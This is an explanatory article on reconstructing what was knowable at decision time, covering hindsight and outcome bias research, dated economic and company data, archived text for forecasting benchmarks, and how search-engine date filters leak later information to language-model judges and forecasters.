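# Reconstructing what was knowable at decision time, so that a judge cannot use later knowledge

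## What a judge should and should not know

Reconstructing what was knowable at decision time means gathering the information a person could have had when they made a decision, and showing a judge only that information. Courts face this task in malpractice suits, regulators when they review failed investments, and hospitals when they review operations. People who build and test language models now face it too, because they grade models on forecasts and plans about past events and often use another model as the judge.

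The *decision time*, t, is the date of the decision or forecast under review. The *information set*, Iₜ, is everything available to the decision-maker on that date, whether or not they used it. If a manager never opened a report lying on the desk, the report was still in the information set, and a judge may fault the manager for not reading it. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards. The *judge* is the person or language model that grades the decision. A *leak* is any information from after t that reaches the judge or, in a test of forecasting, the forecaster.

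The judge's task is to grade an action a given Iₜ. Decision theorists usually write the quality of an action as its expected utility:

Q(a | Iₜ) = Σₒ P(o | Iₜ, a) × U(o)

Here P(o | Iₜ, a) is the probability of outcome o if the decision-maker takes action a, given the information available at the time, Iₜ, and U(o) is how good that outcome would be. A judge who also uses the actual outcome, o*, gives it a probability of 1 and every other outcome 0. The sum then reduces to U(o*), so the judge is grading only the result.

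A case from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) illustrates the difference between what a judge should and should not know. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If we count only years of life and assume that the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, he can expect an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. These figures are the same whether he survives the operation or dies from it.

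In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) also objects to scoring decisions by their results, because the decision-maker does not control how the uncertainty resolves. His study includes insurance decisions by two language models. He would accept such scoring only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

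### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Knowing the outcome can distort a judge's view through hindsight bias and outcome bias. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias leads the judge to rate a decision by its result, even when the probabilities are fixed and the judge knows them. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates the distinction with a risky operation that kills the patient. An observer with hindsight bias thinks the surgeon should have foreseen the death, while one with outcome bias thinks worse of the decision, or of the surgeon, however likely they think the death was.

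*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 article) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read an account of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that reported one of the endings as true, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four read a false report. Among the English-speaking students, those who saw no ending gave a British victory 33.8%, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. A report of a Gurka victory raised the Gurkas' chances from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across six versions of the experiment, the reported ending was rated more likely in all 24 such comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False reports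 also raised the estimates, so the effect cannot come from the real ending having been the likely one all along.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". A Hebrew-speaking group rated it 4.28 when told no outcome, 5.78 when told the British had won and 4.11 when told the Gurkas had won. This matters for anyone who writes instructions for judges, because knowing the outcome changes how a judge reads the file as well as the number he gives at the end.

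Fischhoff then gave eighty new students an ending and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known it, an instruction people now also try on language models. The students still rated the reported endings 9.2 points too high, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the earlier 10.8. In a third experiment, students had to guess how other students who did not know the ending had answered, much as a judge asks what somebody else could have foreseen. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

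These exact figures deserve some caution. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, one successful and two not. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference between the two kinds of judgment, and got a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failed attempt, from 2024, has the same unusual add-on about depressive symptoms, so the two may not be independent. Research on hindsight bias extends well beyond this one design. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) cites a review that counted over 800 articles, though not all of them necessarily found the bias. It seems safe to believe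 that the bias exists, but not to assume that it will be 9 or 10 points in a new setting.

Baron and Hershey wanted to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, so their bypass case states the operation's 8% death rate. Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

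A later experiment in the same article used monetary gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the page stated. This addressed the concern that the students might have assumed the physician knew more than that. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated a gamble 9.91 points higher when it won than when it lost. They also rated a choice 5.03 points higher when the option not taken turned out badly. The outcome of the rejected option is therefore also a leak, and it is easy to overlook when removing later knowledge from a file.

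The replication evidence is better here. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online and showed each person only one outcome. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after success and 0.68 after failure. Only 44 of them said that outcomes should not count, whereas nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked in the original study did. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). Neither study included a group that saw no outcome, so they don't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

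Hindsight bias and outcome bias need different remedies. Giving the judge correct probabilities addresses the first but not the second, as the roulette wheel shows. Blank and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory when they asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about the decision to award the 2012 Olympics to London. People's ratings of the decision were independently linked to how well they thought the Games had gone and how foreseeable they thought that outcome had been. The study is correlational, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

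The argument for letting the judge see the outcome has some merit, and Baron and Hershey accept part of it. They separate what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If much of the decision-maker's knowledge is missing from the file, a disaster is some evidence that the missing part contained warnings. An outcome is also evidence about the odds, just as a card drawn from an unknown deck is evidence about the deck. But that evidence should inform the next decision, not the judgment of this one, because the decision-maker had not yet seen the outcome. The outcome also becomes less useful as a clue to the missing information as the file becomes more complete, and it has no value as a clue once the judge has all of Iₜ. I think this is the most important point, because hiding the outcome from a judge who has a thin file withholds useful evidence. A reconstruction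 therefore has to include the earlier information as carefully as it excludes the later information.

Motavalli and Nestel give an example of hindsight bias in which two students treat a simulated ward patient whose blood pressure is falling. They set up a drip, look for a diagnosis, and call for help only after his heart stops. In the debriefing everyone agrees that they should have called much earlier, although the pressure had at one point been recovering and calling would have taken time away from the patient. According to Motavalli and Nestel's review, knowing about hindsight bias has not been shown to reduce it. They suggest, among other things, pausing the simulation for discussion before the outcome is known.

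### Documents and weights

Withholding the outcome from a human judge is mostly a matter of cutting the ending from the file and picking readers who do not know the case. Fischhoff's no-ending group could assess a war of 1814 in the twentieth century because they had never heard how it ended. Hiding the outcome is easy for most business decisions and local planning disputes, but hard for famous events.

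A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In *pretraining*, developers run the network through a huge collection of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next fragment better. The weights come to encode what the text repeats often enough, but they carry no dates that would let a developer later remove everything after a given month. A *language-model judge* is a language model prompted to grade a decision. It receives the case, the decision and a marking scheme, and returns a score. It costs little to run and works quickly. Some developers also use its scores to train a second model, the *policy*, whose plans or forecasts it grades.

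Later knowledge can reach this judge through its prompt or through its weights. A document in the prompt may contain it, for example a web page with an old date and a recent edit. The question itself can also give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the tester is grading the answer in 2025 can work out that it must be no, because a yes could not have come before 2026. The weights can supply later knowledge even when nothing in the prompt reveals it.

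An organiser can delete later information from the file, but nobody can delete it from the judge's weights in the same way. Suppose that a judge trained in 2025 has to grade a plan from January 2020 to open a chain of restaurants, and that the organiser has removed everything written after that month from the file. The judge's training text still covers the pandemic, so the judge may mark the plan down for small cash reserves. This would look like ordinary prudence, with no mention of a virus. Fischhoff's relevance ratings show the same effect in people. Knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important to them, and the reasons they then give seem to come from the file.

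An organiser can look for a human judge who happened to miss the news, but any broadly trained model whose training text runs past the event has probably encountered it, unless the event was obscure. Paleka and colleagues warn that the date a developer reports for the end of that text is only a rough guide. The date may refer only to pretraining, while examples of users' preferences that the developer collected later add a little knowledge of subsequent events.

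### Why anyone tests on the past

Forecasts are the easiest decisions to grade because a formula can do it. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the *Brier score* is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on a set of questions where 70% is the best figure anyone could reach from Iₜ. The score is 0.09 each time the event happens and 0.49 each time it does not, so the long-run average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, and one who has seen the answers gets 0.

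We learn little from a single score, because the same forecast can score 0.09 or 0.49 here. Luck averages out over many questions, so outcomes are a fair way to judge a long run of forecasts but a poor way to judge a single decision. Averaging does not remove the advantage of leaked later knowledge, however. No honest forecaster can expect to do better than 0.21 on these questions, so a forecaster with a leak will beat a skilled one without it. A plan for a merger or an evacuation happens once and has no such scoring formula, so somebody has to read it and grade the reasoning.

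A *backtest* replays a past situation whose outcome is known. The tester chooses a past time t, supplies only information from before t, and compares the answer with what happened. Paleka and colleagues consider it ideal to ask about events that are still open and wait for the outcomes. But that can take months or years, which is too long for developers who want to compare this month's model with last month's now.

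A tester could restrict the backtest to events from after the model's training, but there are few of those, and each new model leaves fewer. Paleka and colleagues found that reported cutoffs, the dates developers give for the end of the training data, have been moving closer to release dates. They advise leaving a few months' margin after the reported cutoff, because a model can have information about later events. The release date is a firm limit unless someone later adds news to the standing instructions the model receives. If a model comes out in May and a tester uses it in September, both the decision and its outcome must fall between those months to be strictly safe, which rules out a plan that takes a year to play out. By the time such a plan has finished, a newer model will have those months in its training data. Anyone who wants to grade long-range decisions by their finished outcomes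 therefore has to use years that every current model has in its training data.

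## Dated records: snapshots, data vintages and web archives

Whoever assembles a case file has to decide which records belong before decision time, t, and which belong after. One record can have three dates. The *event date* is when the thing it describes happened, the *publication date* is when people could first read about it, and the *storage date* is when somebody saved this version. For a company's annual results, these could be the last day of the financial year, the morning of the press release, and the evening a data vendor copied the figures into its database.

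Filtering records by event date lets later knowledge in. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of a question posed on 1 July 2026 about British economic growth in the second quarter. The quarter had ended the day before, but the Office for National Statistics did not publish its first estimate until 13 August. A filter that admits everything about events before July would let through that estimate, which answers the question.

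The publication date is in principle the right one to use, because the information set contains what the decision-maker could have read. But it is often just a line at the top of a web page, and the publisher can rewrite the text below without changing it. The date an archive stored the page is more reliable. If the archive copied a public page on 3 March, every word in the copy was public by then. Using storage dates keeps later knowledge out of the file, but it can also leave out pages the decision-maker could have read. For example, a page published on 1 March and stored on 10 March would be missing from a file for 5 March.

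### Asking for a record as of a date

An *as-of query* retrieves a record as it stood on a chosen date. It returns the last version stored on or before that date. If there is no such version, it should return a blank.

In an invented example, a statistics office reports on 30 April that a region's factory output grew 2.1% in the first quarter of the year. It revises the figure to 1.4% on 31 May and to −0.3% on 30 September. An archive stores each version on the day it appears.

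| Decision time | As-of query returns | Today's database returns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | nothing | −0.3% |
| 10 May | 2.1% | −0.3% |
| 1 July | 1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1 October | −0.3% | −0.3% |

Suppose a manufacturer signed the lease on a second plant on 10 May. A judge who sees 2.1% will think the firm was expanding in a growing region, but one who sees −0.3% will think it was expanding into a downturn. The entry for 15 April is blank because nobody had a figure for the quarter yet, even though it was over, so the judge should not fault a manager for lacking one.

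### Economic data and ALFRED

Economists call each dated version of a data series a *vintage*. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes current economic series in a free database called FRED. Whenever the bank updates a series there, it stores the previous version in an archive called ALFRED, as The FRED Blog's *Discover econ history with FRASER and ALFRED* (2024) explains.

ALFRED attaches a *real-time period* to each value, which runs from the day the value became known until the day another replaced it. St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED®* gives the example of American unemployment in January 1990. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 5.3% on 2 February 1990, and the figure became 5.4% on 8 March 1996. To get the figures as of t, a program sets both the start and the end of the real-time period to t. According to St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods*, both settings default to today's date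 on almost all requests. A developer who forgets to set them gets plausible numbers that include every revision since, with no warning.

Some revisions are large enough to change a judge's view of a decision. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* describes the American employment figures for September 2017, the month after Hurricane Harvey and the month of Hurricane Irma. The first release, in early October, showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but the next two showed gains of as many as 38,000. An official who argued for emergency help in mid-October would have seen the reported loss, and a judge who has only the later numbers may mistake the argument for panic. Statisticians always revise employment figures twice as more employers report, and again each year to align them with administrative records.

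An as-of query should also return errors that were corrected later. On 6 January 2021 the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index showed an erroneous 300% spike, which its publishers corrected the next day. Anyone who used the index on 6 January saw the wrong number, so the file should include it. The judge can still ask whether a careful analyst would have doubted a jump of that size.

ALFRED's coverage differs from series to series. The St. Louis Fed's *Releases* lists 396 statistical releases, each with its own first date. One retail sales release starts in January 1966, while the ADP National Employment Report, a private count of jobs, starts in February 2011. An organiser has to check that each series in the file reaches back to t. The current figure is a poor substitute for a missing one because it doesn't show how much it has been revised.

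For *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) used ALFRED to build a panel of 258 monthly files, running from January 2005 to June 2026. Each file holds American economic figures as published by that month. Jia was testing whether a date in the prompt triggers a language model's memory of the period, and revised figures would have mixed later knowledge into every case. The panel is a good model for grading economic decisions, but it covers only part of the information available to a decision-maker. A central banker in September 2008 would also have had newspapers, staff forecasts and calls from worried banks, and ALFRED stores none of these.

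### Company accounts and Enron

Company accounts change after publication too, and many financial databases overwrite the old figures. Breitschwerdt (2015), in *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals*, traces Siemens's operating income for the financial year ending 30 September 2012. Siemens announced €7,044 million in a press release on 8 November, gave €6,929 million in its audited report of 28 November, and restated the figure as €6,372 million a year later.

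A database that labels figures only by the end of the financial year would give €6,372 million for 30 September 2012, more than a year before anyone had seen that number. Researchers try to repair this with a *lag*, which means that they treat each figure as unknown until a fixed number of days after the year ends. Breitschwerdt compares the results for a search made in September 2014 (in millions of euros):

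| Date in the backtest | Latest published figure | No lag | 45-day lag | 75-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2012 | none | 6,372 | none | none |
| 15 November 2012 | 7,044 | 6,372 | 6,372 | none |
| 30 November 2012 | 6,929 | 6,372 | 6,372 | none |
| 31 December 2012 | 6,929 | 6,372 | 6,372 | 6,372 |
| 31 December 2013 | 6,372 | 6,372 | 6,372 | 6,372 |

With the 75-day lag, the results stay hidden for weeks after they became public, and the number that then appears did not yet exist at that date. No lag would correct the number, because a lag changes only when it appears. The timing is also rough, because filing deadlines vary. The largest American companies have had 60 days to file their annual reports since late 2006 and the smallest have had 90, while London's market for smaller companies allows six months.

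Breitschwerdt also found that 78% of more than 5,500 companies in developed markets had restated their audited annual revenue at least once within 400 days. That figure includes harmless restatements after mergers or changes in accounting rules. He also had a commercial reason to stress the problem, because he worked for a vendor that sells databases with the original figures. But the Siemens dates are easy to check, and they show that a lag cannot replace a stored version.

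In a filing of 8 November 2001, the American energy company Enron (2001) announced that it would restate its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and for the first two quarters of 2001, and that nobody should rely on the earlier versions. It had wrongly left three entities out of its accounts. Enron estimated that the change would cut its net income by $96 million for 1997, $113 million for 1998, $250 million for 1999 and $132 million for 2000. With small corrections for the first three quarters of 2001, the total was $586 million, which the Los Angeles Times article *Enron Reissues Financial Reports* put at about 20% of the company's net income over the period.

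Suppose a pension fund bought Enron shares in June 2000 and a judge now reviews the purchase. If the database holds only the restated accounts, the judge will see 1999 profits $250 million lower than those the fund saw, and may ask why the fund ignored the lower figure. To review the purchase fairly, the judge needs to know whether the original accounts contained warnings that a careful investor would have noticed, but cannot find out without those accounts. Breitschwerdt reports that many databases no longer hold them.

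Later accounts of the restatement can get its date wrong. Breitschwerdt places it in October 2001. Paleka and colleagues, who cite him, place it in 2002 and give the affected years as 1998 to 2001. A judge who relied on the October date when reviewing a loan made to Enron on 1 November 2001 would wrongly assume that the lender could have seen the restated accounts, which did not exist until a week later. Dates in a case file should come from the original document wherever there is one.

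### Frozen collections of text

Most of what a decision-maker reads has no vintages. News sites and forums change without keeping a public history, so researchers save a large, fixed collection of text. A search tool then shows a forecaster only the text from before t.

Wikipedia is an exception, because it stores every revision of every article with the time of the edit. Wang and his co-authors use this in the archive for their benchmark, FABench, which has 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. The archive includes 684 Wikipedia articles on the people and topics in the questions, each in its last revision before that date. It also includes about 20.1 million news pages from CC-News, a continuous crawl of news sites by the non-profit Common Crawl. They admit a news page only if the crawler captured it before t, which means it was public by then, so they don't need to check the archive page by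 page.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same crawl but dates the pages differently. For its 18.8 million articles, it uses the publication or modification date in the page's metadata, and falls back on the crawl time only when that date is missing. This makes articles that the crawler reached late available from their stated dates, but it brings back the problem that a page's text can change after its publication date. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 3 March and rewrites it on 20 March without updating the date, and the crawler arrives on 25 March. A forecaster placed on 5 March would then read the text of 20 March. Forecast-Dojo also screens its events for leaked outcomes, which should catch the worst cases.

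Forecast-Dojo asks each question at several dates, so its results offer a rough check on whether its news is dated correctly. With search tools, the average Brier score of twelve models fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while without tools it stayed flat. This pattern is expected if the models receive news in the right order, but a small leak of later news would not change it. *FutureSim* (2026) also releases news articles day by day as models answer 330 questions about the first three months of 2026.

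#### Hindcast

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses the discussion forum Reddit instead of news sites. Its questions come from Polymarket, a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price, between 0 and 1 dollar, can serve as the traders' estimate of the event's probability. Each question therefore has an outcome and a human forecast from any date on which the market was open.

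The archive contains about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments from 20 Reddit forums between January 2024 and January 2026. It comes from monthly collections that stay the same even if somebody later edits or deletes a post on the live site. Every search and lookup checks that each document was created before *t*. Searches also skip the months after *t*, and the model cannot turn off either safeguard. A later post could therefore reach the model through a search only if both failed.

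The test covers 216 questions and nine models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered the questions five times from memory and five times with the archive, and each score is the average of five runs. The archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, from 0.234 to 0.179. One small model got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318. With the archive, three models, including that one, still scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question.

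The benefit depended on what people had written beforehand. Across eight of the models, the archive corrected more answers than it made wrong on sport, awards and trading, where users discuss checkable facts in the weeks before the event. On entertainment, it made 31 more answers wrong than it corrected. Nearly all of those questions asked whether a song would top the American chart that week, and most songs do not. Models without the archive usually answered no, while models with it found fans predicting success and treated their enthusiasm as evidence. All of those posts were available at t, so a file can mislead its reader even if it contains no leaks.

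The choice of questions probably makes the archive look more useful than it is. For each candidate question, an automated search looked for evidence on both sides and rated how strongly the evidence supported the side that turned out to be right. Ye, Dineen and colleagues kept only questions with strong evidence. They reasonably wanted to exclude topics that Reddit had barely mentioned, but because the rating uses the outcome, questions on which the discussion pointed firmly to the wrong answer were less likely to be included. A judge of real decisions will meet many such cases, in which a sensible decision turns out badly.

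The quality filter may also let in later knowledge. It drops any post or comment with a voting score below 5, and some votes may come after t. A prediction that came true could then collect enough votes to stay in the archive, while an equally reasonable one that failed is dropped. The test *created before t* would not catch this, because both posts pass it. Ye, Dineen and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, and the effect may be small.

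The archive also ends on 31 January 2026, and for most questions t is that last day. The median gap between t and the market's close is 23 days. Hindcast therefore mainly tests forecasts a few weeks ahead. Questions that close later will need a newer copy of Reddit to keep the evidence fresh.

#### The price as a record

Hindcast's main results table gives only scores against the outcome, but scoring against the price is also worth considering when building a judge. The price at t is a dated record of what informed people thought likely before the outcome, so a judge can compare a forecast with it without learning what happened next. However, prices exist only for questions that people bet on, and traders can be wrong.

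Prediction markets are still hard to beat. In Forecast-Dojo, the market's Brier score was 0.498 and the best model's was 0.546. Most Forecast-Dojo questions have more than two possible answers, so these scores are not comparable with Hindcast's. In FABench, the three best models scored slightly better than the market, but on only 54 questions. FABench blocks pages from known prediction markets, because a model that finds the price can copy it.

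#### Bench to the Future

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) uses saved copies of ordinary web pages. The first edition had hundreds of questions, each with tens of thousands of stored pages. FutureSearch, the forecasting company that developed it, has since published larger editions, the third with 2,386 questions (FutureSearch, 2026). When a model searches, the system runs a live web search, removes every result it has no stored page for, and writes new extracts from the stored pages that remain. The model therefore reads old text, but today's search engine chooses and orders it, which can leak later knowledge.

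FutureSearch describes the pages in the third edition as crawled before each question resolved. This keeps the final answer out, but doesn't guarantee that the pages were stored before t. Suppose a question opens on 1 May, the crawler saves pages on 20 May, and the question resolves on 30 June. A forecast dated 1 May could then draw on nearly three weeks of later news. The organiser can avoid this by setting t no earlier than the crawl, or by checking the date of each page.

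A model might also behave differently on stored pages than on the open web, which would make the test less informative. Wildman and colleagues report that forecasts on past questions gave results comparable to forecasts made with the internet on questions that were still open. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Research Bench* that agents with stored pages did about as well as agents on the live web across 89 research tasks. Both reports come from the company that built the system. Similar scores are good evidence that the stored pages contain enough information to work with, but they are little help in detecting leaks, since a leak could raise a score that sparse pages had lowered.

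Bench to the Future has to collect its pages while each question is open, so its developers must choose the questions in advance. A general news crawl lets an organiser choose them afterwards, for any date the crawl covers. It also collects pages before anyone knows which stories will become important, whereas a person who gathers documents in 2026 for a case from 2023 already knows. Paleka and colleagues similarly propose keeping separate indexes of good web pages for different periods.

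Hindcast's collection begins in January 2024 and Forecast-Dojo's in March 2025, so neither could help a judge assess the January 2020 plan to open a restaurant chain. Both projects dropped questions for which their archives held too little evidence. A judge who has to grade a particular decision cannot drop it, and will usually have to look for the missing pages in a general web archive.

### Web archives

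The best-known web archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive. Its programs visit web pages and save what they receive, and each saved copy is called a *capture*. For each capture, the archive's index lists the page's address, the time to the second, the content type, a status code showing whether the request succeeded, and a checksum (a short string computed from the content that changes if the content does).

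The time of a capture is a storage date, which shows that the page was online at that moment but not when the publisher first posted it. The status code matters because a capture can be a copy of an error message. If the latest capture before t has a "not found" code, the organiser should go back to the last successful one and note that the page may have been offline at t. A capture can also hold a login form or a cookie notice, since the archive saves what the website sent to its crawler, and a subscriber may have seen something else.

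Many web archives accept requests by date through the Memento protocol (RFC 7089). A program sends a page's address and the desired date to a service called a *TimeGate*, which selects one of the stored versions, called *mementos*, and directs the program to it. The reply includes the date of that version. A program can also request a *TimeMap*, which lists all the stored versions with their dates.

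The specification does not prescribe how a TimeGate picks a version, and a common method is to return the capture closest to the requested date, whether earlier or later. This is usually fine for a historian, but it can show a judge information from after the decision. Suppose an archive holds captures of a company's product page from 1 March and 20 June, and the decision under review dates from 1 June. The March capture is 92 days away and the June capture only 19, so a request for 1 June returns the 20 June capture. If that page mentions a recall announced on 10 June, the judge will read about it in a file labelled 1 June.

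The as-of rule gives the March capture. To apply it, the organiser's program should fetch the TimeMap, discard every version later than t, and take the latest one left. It should then compare the date in the reply with t, because an archive may redirect a request to a neighbouring capture. The March page is three months old and lacks anything the company added in April or May. Another archive may have a capture from those months. If none does, the organiser should tell the judge about the gap, so the judge does not assume the March page was still current.

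Even a capture with the right date can contain later material. A web page's main file usually holds the text and the addresses of images, style sheets, scripts and embedded frames, which the archive captures separately, often at different times. When somebody opens the old page, the archive may use the capture of each part that is closest in time to the page's own, even if it is later. An article captured on 1 March can therefore appear with a chart captured on 20 June. If the website replaced the chart each month under the same address, the reader sees June figures beside March text, on a page dated March.

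For a language-model judge, the simplest remedy is to extract only the text of the main file. This removes most of the mixed dates, but it also removes charts and tables that the decision-maker may have relied on. An organiser who needs a particular chart or table can look up the archived captures of that item and apply the as-of rule again. Screenshots need the same care, because a screenshot taken today of an archived page combines content from different dates in one image and hides those dates.

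Gaps are harder to repair. A crawler may have visited a page only once a year, or never. Publishers can block an archive's crawlers or ask the archive to withdraw saved pages, and much of what professionals read requires a subscription. So the surviving pages are not a random sample of what was public at t. A file built from them could include free blog posts about a company but omit the trade journal its managers read every week. The judge would then either excuse the managers for overlooking a warning in that journal or blame them for ignoring rumours the journal had disproved.

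The Wayback Machine is also built mainly for looking up known addresses, and a person choosing them after the event tends to think of the pages that later proved important. It helps to take the addresses from sources that already existed at t, such as the footnotes of a board paper or the links in an old newsletter. For decisions inside an organisation, dated emails, meeting papers and server backups are better still, because they can show what the decision-maker received and when.

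## Why date limits in search engines fail

Collecting old pages from an archive is slow, so most people who run backtests rely on a search engine's date limit or on the publication date a page gives. On Google, adding "before:2021-11-18" to a query restricts the results to pages that Google dates before 18 November 2021. DuckDuckGo lets users set a range of dates. Both engines filter by the date they have attached to a page, but the link opens the page as it stands today.

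### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often these limits fail. They took 393 questions that had resolved between 2021 and 2025 from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. The researchers ran the queries with the date limit set to the day the question opened, and downloaded about 100 different pages per question. They collected 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

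Next, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored each page from 0 to 4 for how much it revealed about the answer. The model was given the page, the question, the date limit and the correct answer. Its instructions illustrated the scale with an invented question, asked in January 2021, about whether countries X and Y would ratify a treaty by 2024.

| Score | What the page gives away | Example |
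|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing later, or nothing relevant | A copyright notice for 2024 |
| 1 | Later news on the topic that does not help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | A strong hint, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer | An official register from 2024 shows that X ratified and Y is not eligible to |

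Later information appeared in 33.2% of the pages from Google and 34.5% of those from DuckDuckGo. Much of it was harmless, but most questions had at least one page where it was not.

| Questions with at least one page scoring | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

To check the model's scores, two people labelled 134 pages by hand. The model's scores matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Its F1 score for detecting pages that gave the answer was 0.82, where 1 would mean it found every such page and flagged no others.

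That is decent agreement, but a single wrongly flagged page is enough to count a whole question as leaking, so false alarms can greatly inflate the percentages for whole questions. If the model gave a 4 to one clean page in 500, that alone would mark about 18% of questions as leaking. A sample of 134 pages is too small to detect an error rate that low. The audit may also have missed leaks, because the model received only selected passages from very long pages.

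#### How few bad pages it takes

If each of n pages independently has a probability p of giving the answer, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Google returned an average of 99 pages per question. Setting the formula equal to 0.41 gives p ≈ 0.0053, so 41% of the questions are exposed even if only about one page in 190 reveals the answer. DuckDuckGo returned 89 pages per question and exposed 54.8% of the questions, which gives a p of about 0.9%.

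In practice leaks cluster, because famous outcomes appear on more pages than obscure ones. If the Google leaks were independent, questions with at least one answer page would have about 1.3 such pages on average. The average was 2.6 on the 93 questions that El Lahib and colleagues used for a forecasting test. If the same holds for all the leaking questions, the average rate across pages is 0.41 × 2.6 / 99, or about 1.1%, twice the estimate that assumes independence.

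Even a low leak rate per page can therefore expose many questions. With 99 independent pages per question, keeping the share of exposed questions to 5% would require that only about one page in 1,900 contain the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, estimates that about 1.65% of the system's search results carry some later knowledge, and *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 1.37% of results even after filtering. These rates include facts that don't settle the question, but at 1.37%, a forecaster who reads 30 independent results per question will see at least one later fact on about a third of questions.

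#### Older questions leak more

The share of pages with later information was highest for the oldest questions. The set had none that opened in 2024.

| Year the question opened | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

Pages for older questions probably contain later information more often because they have had more time to change, although the questions also differ from year to year. More than half of the Google pages belong to questions from 2025, which pulls the overall rate down to a third. Someone reviewing an older decision should expect a higher rate. The January 2020 plan to open a chain of restaurants predates every question in the audit, so an organiser using a date-limited search for background on it might well find later information on half the pages.

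### How later text gets past the limit

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens. The simplest is that somebody updates an old page. One question, opened on 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its publisher had since added launches through 2023. The organiser can avoid this by reading an archived copy from before t instead of the live page.

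For the same question, Google also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information. But the website displayed a box of related articles next to it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. The organiser can keep the live page if a program extracts only the article, but a program that copies all the text on the page will also copy the box.

Wrong timestamps are harder to handle, because a second check on the date misses them too. A question opened on 18 November 2021 asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One search result was a tracker of candidates in the 2020 American election. The page said it was last updated in 2020, but its text included Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January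 to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

The fourth kind of leak comes from what a page leaves out. For a question from October 2021 on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened. El Lahib and colleagues never scored such omissions above 3, since a timeline can be incomplete. A program that deletes sentences about later events would not remove this leak, because the clue is a missing sentence. The organiser has to drop the whole page, which should have been easy here because its web address contains 2025/06.

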